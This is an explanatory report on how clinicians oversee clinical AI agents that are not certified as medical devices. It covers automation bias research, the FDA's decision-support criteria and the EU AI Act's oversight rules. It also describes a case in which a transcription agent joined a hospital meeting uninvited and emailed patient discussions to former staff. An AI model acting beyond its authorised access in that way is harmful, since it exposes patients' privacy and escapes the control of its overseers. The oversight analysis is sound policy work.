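# Human oversight of clinical AI agents that are not certified as medical devices

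## What clinical AI agents, device certification and automation bias are

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps of clinical work rather than only answering questions. Hospitals, clinics and telehealth companies use these agents to write visit notes, reply to patients, draft orders and renew prescriptions. Many have never gone through review as medical devices, the legal category for products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The safety of those systems depends largely on a clinician whose job is to catch their mistakes. Researchers have long studied how well people do that job, mostly in aviation and process control. Their main concern is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions.

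Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), a summary of a paper by Oscar Freyer and colleagues, describes the model as a controller that calls on databases, image-analysis tools and patient records, handles errors and recognizes when the task is complete. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, sort the same abilities into planning, action, reflection (checking results so far) and memory. A system with these abilities is an agent however closely a person supervises it, even if a doctor must sign every order. The October 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats the degree of autonomy as a separate matter, and Ardic (2026) calls human oversight a safeguard for deployment, not an ability of the agent.

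### One repeat prescription, step by step

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an agent that renews prescriptions in Utah under a state trial. Its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) describes the process. The agent confirms the patient's location and identity, then briefly asks about the drug and the patient's current health. It retrieves the prescription history from Surescripts, a national prescription network, and checks the drug against a commercial database of interactions, allergies and contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). If these steps raise no concerns, the renewal goes to the pharmacy; otherwise, the patient is referred to a licensed physician.

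The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the record the agent reads as a fill record, which shows only which drugs pharmacies dispensed. A full health record might also show kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, or a discharge summary from a hospital that stopped the drug while the prescription was still listed as active. The Office points out that many human prescribers renew prescriptions with no better information, but in either case the interview has to supply what the record lacks. For blood thinners, the Office proposed set questions about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started drugs such as aspirin, and planned procedures, with any "yes" sending the case to a physician. These questions can catch problems a patient notices, but not a decline in kidney function without symptoms. The Office also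 wanted current laboratory values on file for these drugs.

The last step is keeping a log. Doctronic sends the state monthly totals of approvals, denials, physician reviews and adverse events. Dinc and Ardic also want an audit trail of the agent's steps, which would let a reviewer find where a case went wrong.

The same patient's doctor might instead use clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The doctor opens the chart, decides to renew the prescription and types the order, and the software displays an alert if it detects a drug interaction. The order doesn't reach the pharmacy until the doctor sends it. If the doctor is distracted, the patient waits for the drug, whereas an agent that is free to act may send the order anyway.

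The agent also gathers the facts its later steps depend on. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, warn that errors can cascade through these steps before any person intervenes. In the renewal case, if the fill record doesn't show that a hospital stopped the tablets, the interview covers a drug the patient should no longer take, the interaction check uses the wrong list of medicines, and the finished request shows no sign of the error. Dinc and Ardic report that, for this reason, many medical agents can take only a fixed set of actions and need explicit human approval for high-impact ones.

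### What device certification examines

Device certification here means official permission to market a product as a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves devices; in Europe, they carry the CE conformity mark.

The process starts from the intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product is for. It largely determines whether the product counts as a device (the American test has several exclusions) and how risky regulators consider it. The Dresden researchers argue that agents fit this process poorly because device rules were written for narrow products that stay the same after sale, while an agent may handle a broad range of tasks and adapt during use.

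The maker then provides evidence of performance, and the amount required depends on the regulatory route. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. Of these, 668 came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Twenty came through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and three through premarket approval, the strictest route. The 510(k) route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, so new products can be cleared by comparison with a weakly tested one.

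Certification also brings a channel for reporting harm after sale. A maker whose product is not legally a device has no duty to report through it. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for 36 of the devices, comprising 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, and 40 devices had been recalled. A device with no reports may be safe, or its users may not have reported anything.

A certificate is therefore weak evidence that patients do better. Nearly half of the 691 public summaries gave no study design, six cited a randomized trial, and three reported patient outcomes. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, did a similar review of devices authorized up to December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered trials. Their count of three probably understates the research, because they found trials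 through links in the FDA's summaries. Lin and colleagues searched the literature by device name and maker, and found at least one peer-reviewed publication for 272 of their 691 devices. But 28 of the 34 linked trials had accuracy or another stand-in measure as their main endpoint, so evidence about patients' health does seem to be lacking.

Conversely, companies can study a product that no device regulator has certified. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought FDA permission, but the company cites a published study of 500 patient encounters in which clinicians agreed with its system's treatment plans 99.2% of the time. That is some evidence, but agreement on treatment plans doesn't show whether the system can spot the rare renewal that should not go through. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*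 (2026) describes the evidence from before the launch as limited. Other agents also have limited evidence. Xu and colleagues graded 29 agents, with uses from note-taking to drug discovery, and placed 20 in their lowest tier, for systems without peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had only early tests, such as simulations and benchmarks.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias takes two forms: commission errors, in which people follow incorrect automated advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

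Clinicians can make a commission error by accepting a computer's wrong interpretation of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that usually comes with such an interpretation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of recordings that the computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

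*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on omission errors with 120 Australian medical students in their final two years. Each student prescribed for nine written cases on a simulated system, and every case included one drug that the patient should not have received. Without an alert system, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8%. When the alert system failed to flag the drug, they missed it in 78%.

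The students missed half the errors without alerts because of gaps in their knowledge, so only the additional 29 percentage points can be attributed to automation bias. The faulty system also raised a false alarm about a safe drug in every case. Students then withheld that drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts. Acting on a false alert in this way is a commission error. Because the system always raised the false alarm when it missed a real danger, the false alarm may itself have drawn attention away from that danger. Another limitation is that the participants were students, although the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and a drug reference was available within the system.

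Physicians can make both errors when they use agents. A physician who signs a renewal because the agent's summary wrongly lists no interactions has made a commission error. A physician who never opens a troubling case because the agent failed to flag it has made an omission error, which is harder to notice afterwards.

### Over-reliance and sensible reliance

Following a machine's advice is often the right thing to do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if a machine's errors have no pattern a person could detect, the most accurate policy is to follow the machine whenever it is more accurate than the person on average, and ignore it otherwise. If the errors do have a pattern, a person who can recognize it may outperform both the machine and their own unaided judgment. For example, an agent might go wrong mainly with patients who have recently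 been in hospital. The paper defines over-reliance strictly, as giving up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one.

To detect this, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. Participants therefore answer once, see the advice, and answer again. Two measures follow:

- Adoption of correct advice: of the cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
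- Resistance to wrong advice: of the cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer. Their term is relative self-reliance.

Take an invented doctor who judges 100 renewal requests, each of which should be either approved or refused.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | Right in all 74 |
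| Wrong | Right | 16 | Switches to the right answer in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Keeps the right answer in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Wrong in all 4 |

The doctor adopts correct advice in 12 of 16 cases (75%) and resists wrong advice in 3 of 6 (50%). The doctor improves from 80 right answers to 89, but the AI alone would have scored 90. Had the doctor resisted all six pieces of wrong advice, the total would have been 92. The doctor ends up agreeing with the AI in 93 cases, but that count includes seven where both are wrong and doesn't measure how often the doctor adopts correct advice or resists wrong advice.

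Clinicians can also rely too little on AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing advice that was right in 19 of the 24 cases. The dermatologists resisted wrong advice 85.6% of the time but adopted correct advice only 10% of the time. Their average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Always following the advice would have scored 79%. Answers near the middle of the sliding scale counted as wrong whichever way they leaned, so some doctors may have moved toward the correct advice without getting credit. Even so, these doctors lost far more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

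Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the two-answer design has no first answer to compare when advice arrives together with the task. A clinician who opens a message or an order that an agent has already drafted is usually in this position. Neither measure works in this case, but researchers can instead plant or find errors and calculate the catch rate, the share of the AI system's errors that a human reviewer notices and corrects.

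### Where the human stands

Oversight arrangements differ mainly in when a person reviews the AI's output and how many cases they review. In review before action, a clinician must approve each AI output before it takes effect. The first phase of the Utah trial works this way, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Only this arrangement gives a person the chance to stop every error, but it also requires the most attention from that person.

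Under supervision with power to intervene, the agent acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it or take over. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, use the common labels "human-in-the-loop" for review before action and "human-on-the-loop" for this kind of supervision. They doubt that the supervisor sees much, and compare the supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

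Escalation is when an AI system hands a case to a human clinician. Goodman and Morgan worry that this depends on the AI recognizing its own limits, which they think it does much less well than answering medical questions. The concern applies less to fixed triggers. A rule that sends every patient who reports unusual bruising to a physician works whether or not the model is uncertain, but such rules cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down.

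In retrospective review, a clinician checks the agent's actions after they have taken effect. The sooner this happens, the more it can protect the individual patient. A reviewer may still be able to call the pharmacy the same afternoon, but by the end of the month the review is mostly useful for avoiding similar errors in future.

Sampled review means checking only a fraction of the agent's actions, so it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 renewals, ten of them dangerous, and a physician checks a random 5%. Even a physician who recognizes every error in the sample has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. With 100 dangerous renewals, that chance falls below 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal that an agent has become generally unreliable, but it leaves most individual errors in place. A clinic that relies on it also needs a way to stop rare dangerous renewals,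 such as escalation rules or prior approval for the riskiest drugs.

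## Which agents fall outside device rules in the United States

The FDA can review an agent as a medical device only if it meets the legal definition of one, which depends largely on the agent's intended use. Containing AI does not by itself make software a device, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. These exclusions apply to individual functions, so the FDA may regulate one function of an agent but not another.

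### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, excludes some software from device rules. The first exclusion covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility. Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, quote the law's examples, which include billing, claims and appointment schedules. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* describes the other exclusions. Software for electronic patient records is exempt if it doesn't interpret or analyze the records for diagnosis or treatment. Wellness apps and software that only stores, transfers or displays data are also exempt.

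An agent that files a finished note in the patient's record is therefore doing exempt work. If it searches the record for a missed diagnosis, it needs the separate exclusion for clinical decision support, which has four criteria:

1. Signals: the software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
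3. Recommendation: it supports a health care professional, or gives the professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software must meet all four criteria to be excluded. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?* explains that Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to undo an exclusion after public notice and comment, but only if the Secretary finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

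### How the FDA reads the four criteria

The FDA sets out its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 6, 2026 and reissued on January 29. Guidance does not bind companies, but it describes which products the FDA intends to regulate. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, has transcribed the January 29 text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

The signals criterion concerns the software's inputs. A potassium result in the patient's record is an acceptable input, but software that turns a test instrument's raw signal into that result is a device. Software is also a device if it analyzes a "pattern", which repeated measurements can form. A single blood-glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern. Photographs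 count as medical images if software analyzes them for a medical purpose, even if they were not taken for one. An agent that answers patients' messages would therefore fail this criterion if it also assessed the photos of rashes that patients attach.

Medical information means the material clinicians ordinarily use, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, published studies and approved drug labels. The FDA expects the relevance of patient information to be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources". Most text-based agents should meet this requirement easily, although the law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not address tools that rely on novel data or proprietary algorithms.

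Under the recommendation criterion, software may give a professional a list of options, even a ranked one, but it may not issue a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or replace the professional's judgment. The FDA's examples of acceptable functions include sets of orders for a doctor to choose from, alerts about drug interactions, reminders about overdue tests, and help with assembling discharge papers. "Professional" covers nurses, pharmacists and other licensed staff as well as doctors.

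Makers must do the most to meet the independent review requirement. The FDA recommends that they describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, its general approach to producing recommendations, the data it relies on and the results of validation studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. In one FDA example, a program ranks cancer drugs by matching the patient to a database of clinical studies. It meets the requirement because the doctor receives the full study reports, can see which studies best match the patient, and learns the reason for the ranking. A similar program for depression treatments fails because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

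Companies that build agents on another firm's language model may find this hard because, as Hall Render points out, they may have little insight into how that model was trained, tested or updated. They can still show the guideline or laboratory result behind a suggestion, and controlled experiments have tested whether showing this evidence helps doctors catch errors. The legal criterion, however, concerns what the software enables a professional to review. The FDA says that some developers may need usability tests, but it does not ask them to report what share of errors doctors catch.

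### Single answers, urgent decisions and patients

The FDA still considers software that gives a single specific answer to be a device. Since January 2026, however, it has applied enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, though the FDA would regulate it if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

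Lawyers describe the FDA's policy on software that gives a single recommendation differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* suggests that such software may not be a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that it still fails the recommendation criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. Their reading fits the text better, and the difference matters because the FDA can reverse that choice without a change in the law. The FDA also hasn't explained how to judge whether an option is the only appropriate one, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out. This leaves much unclear for agents, which often produce one draft rather than several options.

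Software for urgent decisions remains a device. The FDA reasons that a professional with a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This group includes alarms for sepsis and stroke and, less obviously, software that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital. A program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway can benefit from enforcement discretion, but one for acute back pain after an injury cannot. Companies have to guess about cases between these examples because, as Covington notes, the FDA has never defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

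The decision-support exclusion doesn't extend to patients or caregivers. Under the guidance, software that supports them or gives them recommendations meets the definition of a device. One of the FDA's examples is a calculator that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take. Other FDA policies may still exempt some low-risk patient software from enforcement. Early drafts of the guidance proposed such a policy for certain consumer tools, but Covington found it in neither the 2022 nor the 2026 final version. The firm also found no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers.

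### Automation bias in the 2022 and 2026 versions

In 2022 the FDA discussed automation bias under the recommendation criterion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reports that the agency considered software more likely to replace a professional's judgment when the software is highly automated or the decision is urgent. The FDA also considered the bias more likely when software gave one answer instead of a list, according to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022).

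In its January 2026 revision, the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger, and also Cooley, found. The discussion is still there in the January 29 text. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) instead reports that the revision removed it and so widened the range of software that escapes device rules. The FDA names both commission and omission errors and says the bias grows when a professional has to act urgently and lacks time to consider other information. The degree of automation and the urgency of the decision therefore still affect whether software is exempt.

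The current passage omits one part of the 2022 reasoning, the connection between automation bias and single answers. The enforcement-discretion policy now covers single answers.

The FDA describes the January 29 reissue as a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. The deleted text was probably the leftover line that National Law Review had noticed under the recommendation criterion three weeks earlier.

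| Subject | September 2022 | January 6, 2026 | January 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Device | Device, with enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate | Unchanged |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | Enforcement discretion in some examples | Unchanged |
| Urgent decisions | Device, under the recommendation criterion | Device, mainly under the independent-review criterion | Leftover reference deleted; still a device |
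| Automation bias | Under the recommendation criterion | Under the independent-review criterion | Unchanged |
| Explaining the algorithm | Detailed account of logic, data and validation | Summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user | Unchanged |

Cooley calls the automation-bias passage controversial, partly because the FDA supports it with a single aerospace paper from 2004. The paper's age is a weak objection, since Lyell and colleagues found both kinds of error in a 2017 prescribing experiment with students. But the experiment raises a problem for the exemption, because the students missed dangerous drugs more often with a faulty alert system than with none, and the FDA's standard examples of non-device software include alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

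### Six systems put to the test

The 2026 guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods a maker might describe to users, even though the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI innovation. Classifying an agent therefore means comparing it with examples that the FDA wrote for other software.

A note-writing scribe, which records a visit and drafts the clinician's note, is the easiest of the six agents to place outside device rules. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority, and Covington notes that the agency has treated some documentation software as administrative support. This changes if the scribe adds its own medical conclusions. The FDA's closest example is a program that summarizes a radiologist's written findings and suggests a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to review. The FDA applies enforcement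 discretion to that program, but would not if the program analyzed the scan itself. Similarly, a scribe that listened to a patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis would be a device.

An inbox reply drafter writes answers to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and send. Replies about appointments or paperwork are administrative. But if a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, the draft contains treatment advice. To claim the exclusion, the maker would have to argue that the software advises the clinician, who then advises the patient. The draft also gives a single answer and may not show the basis for it. It could qualify for enforcement discretion if only one answer is appropriate and the clinician can see the supporting facts. Advice without those facts probably would not meet the independent-review criterion. If the system sends the advice without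 a clinician's approval, it is giving recommendations to a patient and the exclusion does not apply.

Whether an agent that prepares orders for signature counts as a device can depend on the form of its output. Suppose any of three antibiotics could treat a patient's infection. An agent that lists all three with its reasons resembles the FDA's examples of non-device software. An agent that fills in an order for one of them, so that the doctor only has to sign, looks like a device because it has produced a specific treatment output when other options were appropriate. The signed prescription could be the same in both cases. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how it will treat AI-generated prescription renewals or referral letters.

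An agent that places orders itself, such as Doctronic's renewal agent now in Utah, has the weakest claim to the exclusion. Hall Render lists "clinically significant action" as one sign that an agent's function may meet the device definition.

A patient phone agent can be partly exempt. Calls to confirm an appointment are administrative, and patient outreach and care coordination may also fall outside device rules, according to Hall Render. If the agent tells a patient what a symptom means or how to change a dose, the decision-support exclusion does not apply. Some companies with patient-facing agents have gone to the FDA. UpDoc, whose agent follows up with patients between visits, received clearance in December 2025 for a function that a clinician supervises, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A language model handles the conversation,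 while a fixed protocol governs the underlying process. Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioral therapy through calls with an AI voice agent, is in an FDA pilot. The pilot exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect real-world data, MedTech Dive reports.

The UpDoc clearance seems to conflict with a statement from the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. The department may not count a product as a generative AI device if its clinical steps follow fixed rules.

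The last system is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a doctor uses at work. A doctor who pastes in a patient's test results and asks for a diagnosis is using it as decision support. But device status depends mainly on what the maker intends, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. If a company sold the same model to doctors as a diagnostic assistant, the four criteria would apply. The FDA has not yet explained how a chatbot for clinicians could meet them. The criteria are also harder to apply to a conversation, which may begin with general information and end with the chatbot telling the doctor what to prescribe.

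### When no professional makes the decision

Congress wrote the decision-support exclusion for software that makes recommendations to a professional, who considers the reasons and then decides. An agent that places an order itself fails the recommendation criterion because it acts without first making a recommendation. It also fails the independent review criterion, even if someone reviews the order later, because nobody examines its basis before it takes effect.

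The maker might argue that the administrative exclusion applies because a doctor made the medical decision in advance by approving a protocol, and the agent only does the paperwork. This reasonably describes software that transmits a signed prescription. It is much less convincing when the agent has to work out whether a patient fits the protocol. With Doctronic's agent, for example, the patient's answers help determine whether the patient gets the drug without first seeing a physician.

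Review before action formally preserves the sequence, but the professional can end up contributing very little. Suppose a doctor receives 80 prepared orders at the end of a clinic and signs them all in ten minutes. Legally the doctor has made all 80 decisions, though in practice the agent has made most of them. The agent's maker could still defend its exempt status by pointing out that every order came with reasons the doctor was free to read. The FDA considers the level of automation, but it has set no minimum review time and no limit on how many outputs one person may approve.

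### Other routes around FDA review

The legal exclusion shapes what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies are concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it will require. Enforcement discretion gives a company less security than the exclusion does, because its product is legally a device and the agency could still decide to regulate it.

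Another argument is that an agent doing a doctor's work is practicing medicine, which the states regulate and the FDA does not. For this reason, some members of an FDA advisory panel on generative AI questioned whether the agency should be involved, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The argument has some merit when a state has approved and supervises the activity, as Utah has with prescription renewals. But device law applies to products, and none of the Cures Act exclusions covers software simply because a state permits its use. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices also uses autonomous prescribing of antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as an example in its risk framework. The example is not a ruling on any product, but it suggests that the FDA does not regard prescribing by software as purely a state matter.

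General-purpose models fall outside device rules because of their intended use. A maker that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and answering questions has not presented it as a medical product, even if many people use it as one. This argument has limits, and Hall Render advises companies assessing whether a function is a device to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own marketing claims. The practical difficulty for a hospital is that the maker may never have tested the model for the task its doctors give it.

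Staff can also bring in agents without permission, which is a failure of hospital control unrelated to the legal definition of a device. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, conducted for the digital security company Imprivata. Of these officials, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. This figure doesn't show what share of tools is unauthorized, and Imprivata has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey also found that 28% of organizations had agents in regular use and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

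An agent can easily enter a hospital's work unnoticed. In 2024, a transcription agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario, Canada, through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This was a privacy breach, not a treatment error, but the same lack of control would matter if an agent could change clinical orders. A hospital can't assign a clinician to review an agent it doesn't know about. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommends credentials that let an agent do only a particular task for a limited time.

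### Arguments for and against the exemption

One argument for a broad exemption is that regulation would burden low-risk tools. Few people would want a scheduling assistant to go through device review. Strict rules can also lead to worse products. Sidley objected in 2022 that adding unlikely options to a clear answer, just to avoid giving a single recommendation, could do more harm than good. National Law Review reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who worried that developers would deliberately limit their software so that it would not count as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI companies, among others, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

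Supporters also value speed. Innolitics argues that a study before launch examines one version of a product on one population, months before anybody uses it, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring after launch can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. This is a good reason to change how the FDA reviews devices, but not to exempt software altogether, because federal law requires neither a study before launch nor reports of harm afterwards for agents that are non-device software.

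The third argument is that a trained clinician stands between the software and the patient. A doctor can examine the patient, knows things missing from the record, and can reject a bad suggestion, just as they can disagree with a textbook. This argument for the exemption assumes that doctors will do these things, which nobody has to test before the software is sold. The FDA warns that professionals over-rely on automated suggestions, but except in urgent uses, its main remedy is to give them more information.

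The four criteria for exemption do not measure risk directly. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the ranking, even though a mistake could be fatal. Software that measures a harmless mole in a photograph is a device because it analyzes an image. Gonzalez and Newberger consider some of the FDA's past oversight of low-risk software too conservative, but they ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are particularly concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

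Hospitals can do some of this checking themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that her institution and similar academic centers examine AI tools closely. She also said that vendors do not always make sure their products keep working well. Small and rural hospitals, which Bettelheim describes as short of money and staff, are less able to make up for that. The exemption is easiest to defend for functions whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, such as a double-booked appointment. For drafted orders and medical advice, the exemption's safety depends on how many errors clinicians catch.

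### The FDA's 2026 request for comments

The FDA has begun to consider rules written for generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

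The central proposal of *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is to rate risk on two scales. The first runs from non-directive information, through directive information and action under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The second scale rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank high. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both were fully autonomous.

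Before sale, makers would test the finished product on benchmarks and then, where necessary, in conditions closer to real care. The proposed benchmarks for agents include recognizing errors in the tools they use and pausing for human approval before irreversible actions. Innolitics reports that the testing topics also include automation bias, under communication with users. These tests could provide some of the evidence about human reviewers that the current exclusion doesn't require, but only for products that count as devices.

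The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, including sampled review by independent clinicians. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which agents are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as a critical omission for developers. The FDA acknowledges that some agents may fall outside device regulation and asks whether those inside it need extra oversight. Its questions about whether users can evaluate an output resemble the independent-review criterion, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the two frameworks do not match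 exactly. In its reply to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to apply the statutory exclusions first and use the risk scales only for software that remains a device.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the health department says the responses will inform future guidance. That guidance may take a while, because the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and Covington notes that key guidance followed only years later. Until the agency issues something new, the January 2026 guidance remains its policy on decision-support software.

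## Oversight rules in Europe, Britain, US states and the medical profession

An agent that falls outside device rules still has to comply with other laws. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but the law firm Baker Donelson's guide *AI Governance in Health Care* lists privacy, wiretapping, anti-discrimination, consumer-protection and professional-licensing laws that apply to health care organizations using AI. The EU's AI Act, British guidance and several state laws address how a clinician should check an agent's work, which most of the laws in the guide do not. Doctors' organizations are arguing about who should be responsible for the harm when that check fails.

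### The EU's AI Act depends on device status

In the EU, whether clinical AI is subject to strict oversight duties depends largely on device law. The AI Act of 2024 reserves those duties for "high-risk" systems. Clinical software is normally high-risk if it is a medical device and EU law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The EU's device regulation requires this assessment for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Makers of class I devices, the lowest risk class, generally assess their own products, so the high-risk duties usually don't apply to AI in that class.

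Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires a hospital that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

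Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. A hospital could try to comply by having a clinician watch the agent work and stop it if necessary. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read the article more strictly, as rejecting full automation for systems that are too risky, but note that it gives no detailed guidance on how to make oversight effective. Awareness of automation bias is only a modest safeguard. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, but still missed most of the dangerous drugs that the system failed to flag.

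The high-risk duties do not cover many of the agents hospitals use most. A scribe that only transcribes is not a device, and neither is a general-purpose chatbot, even if a doctor consults it about a patient. However, the Act lists some health uses as high-risk whether or not the software is a device, including triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services. An agent that renewed prescriptions by itself would probably count as a device in Europe, because it would be making treatment decisions.

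None of this is binding yet for AI in medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties for these products were originally due to start on August 2, 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to August 2028.

### Britain's National Commission

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to propose new rules for AI in health care. The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. The government accepted all of them on October 6 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but they are not yet law.

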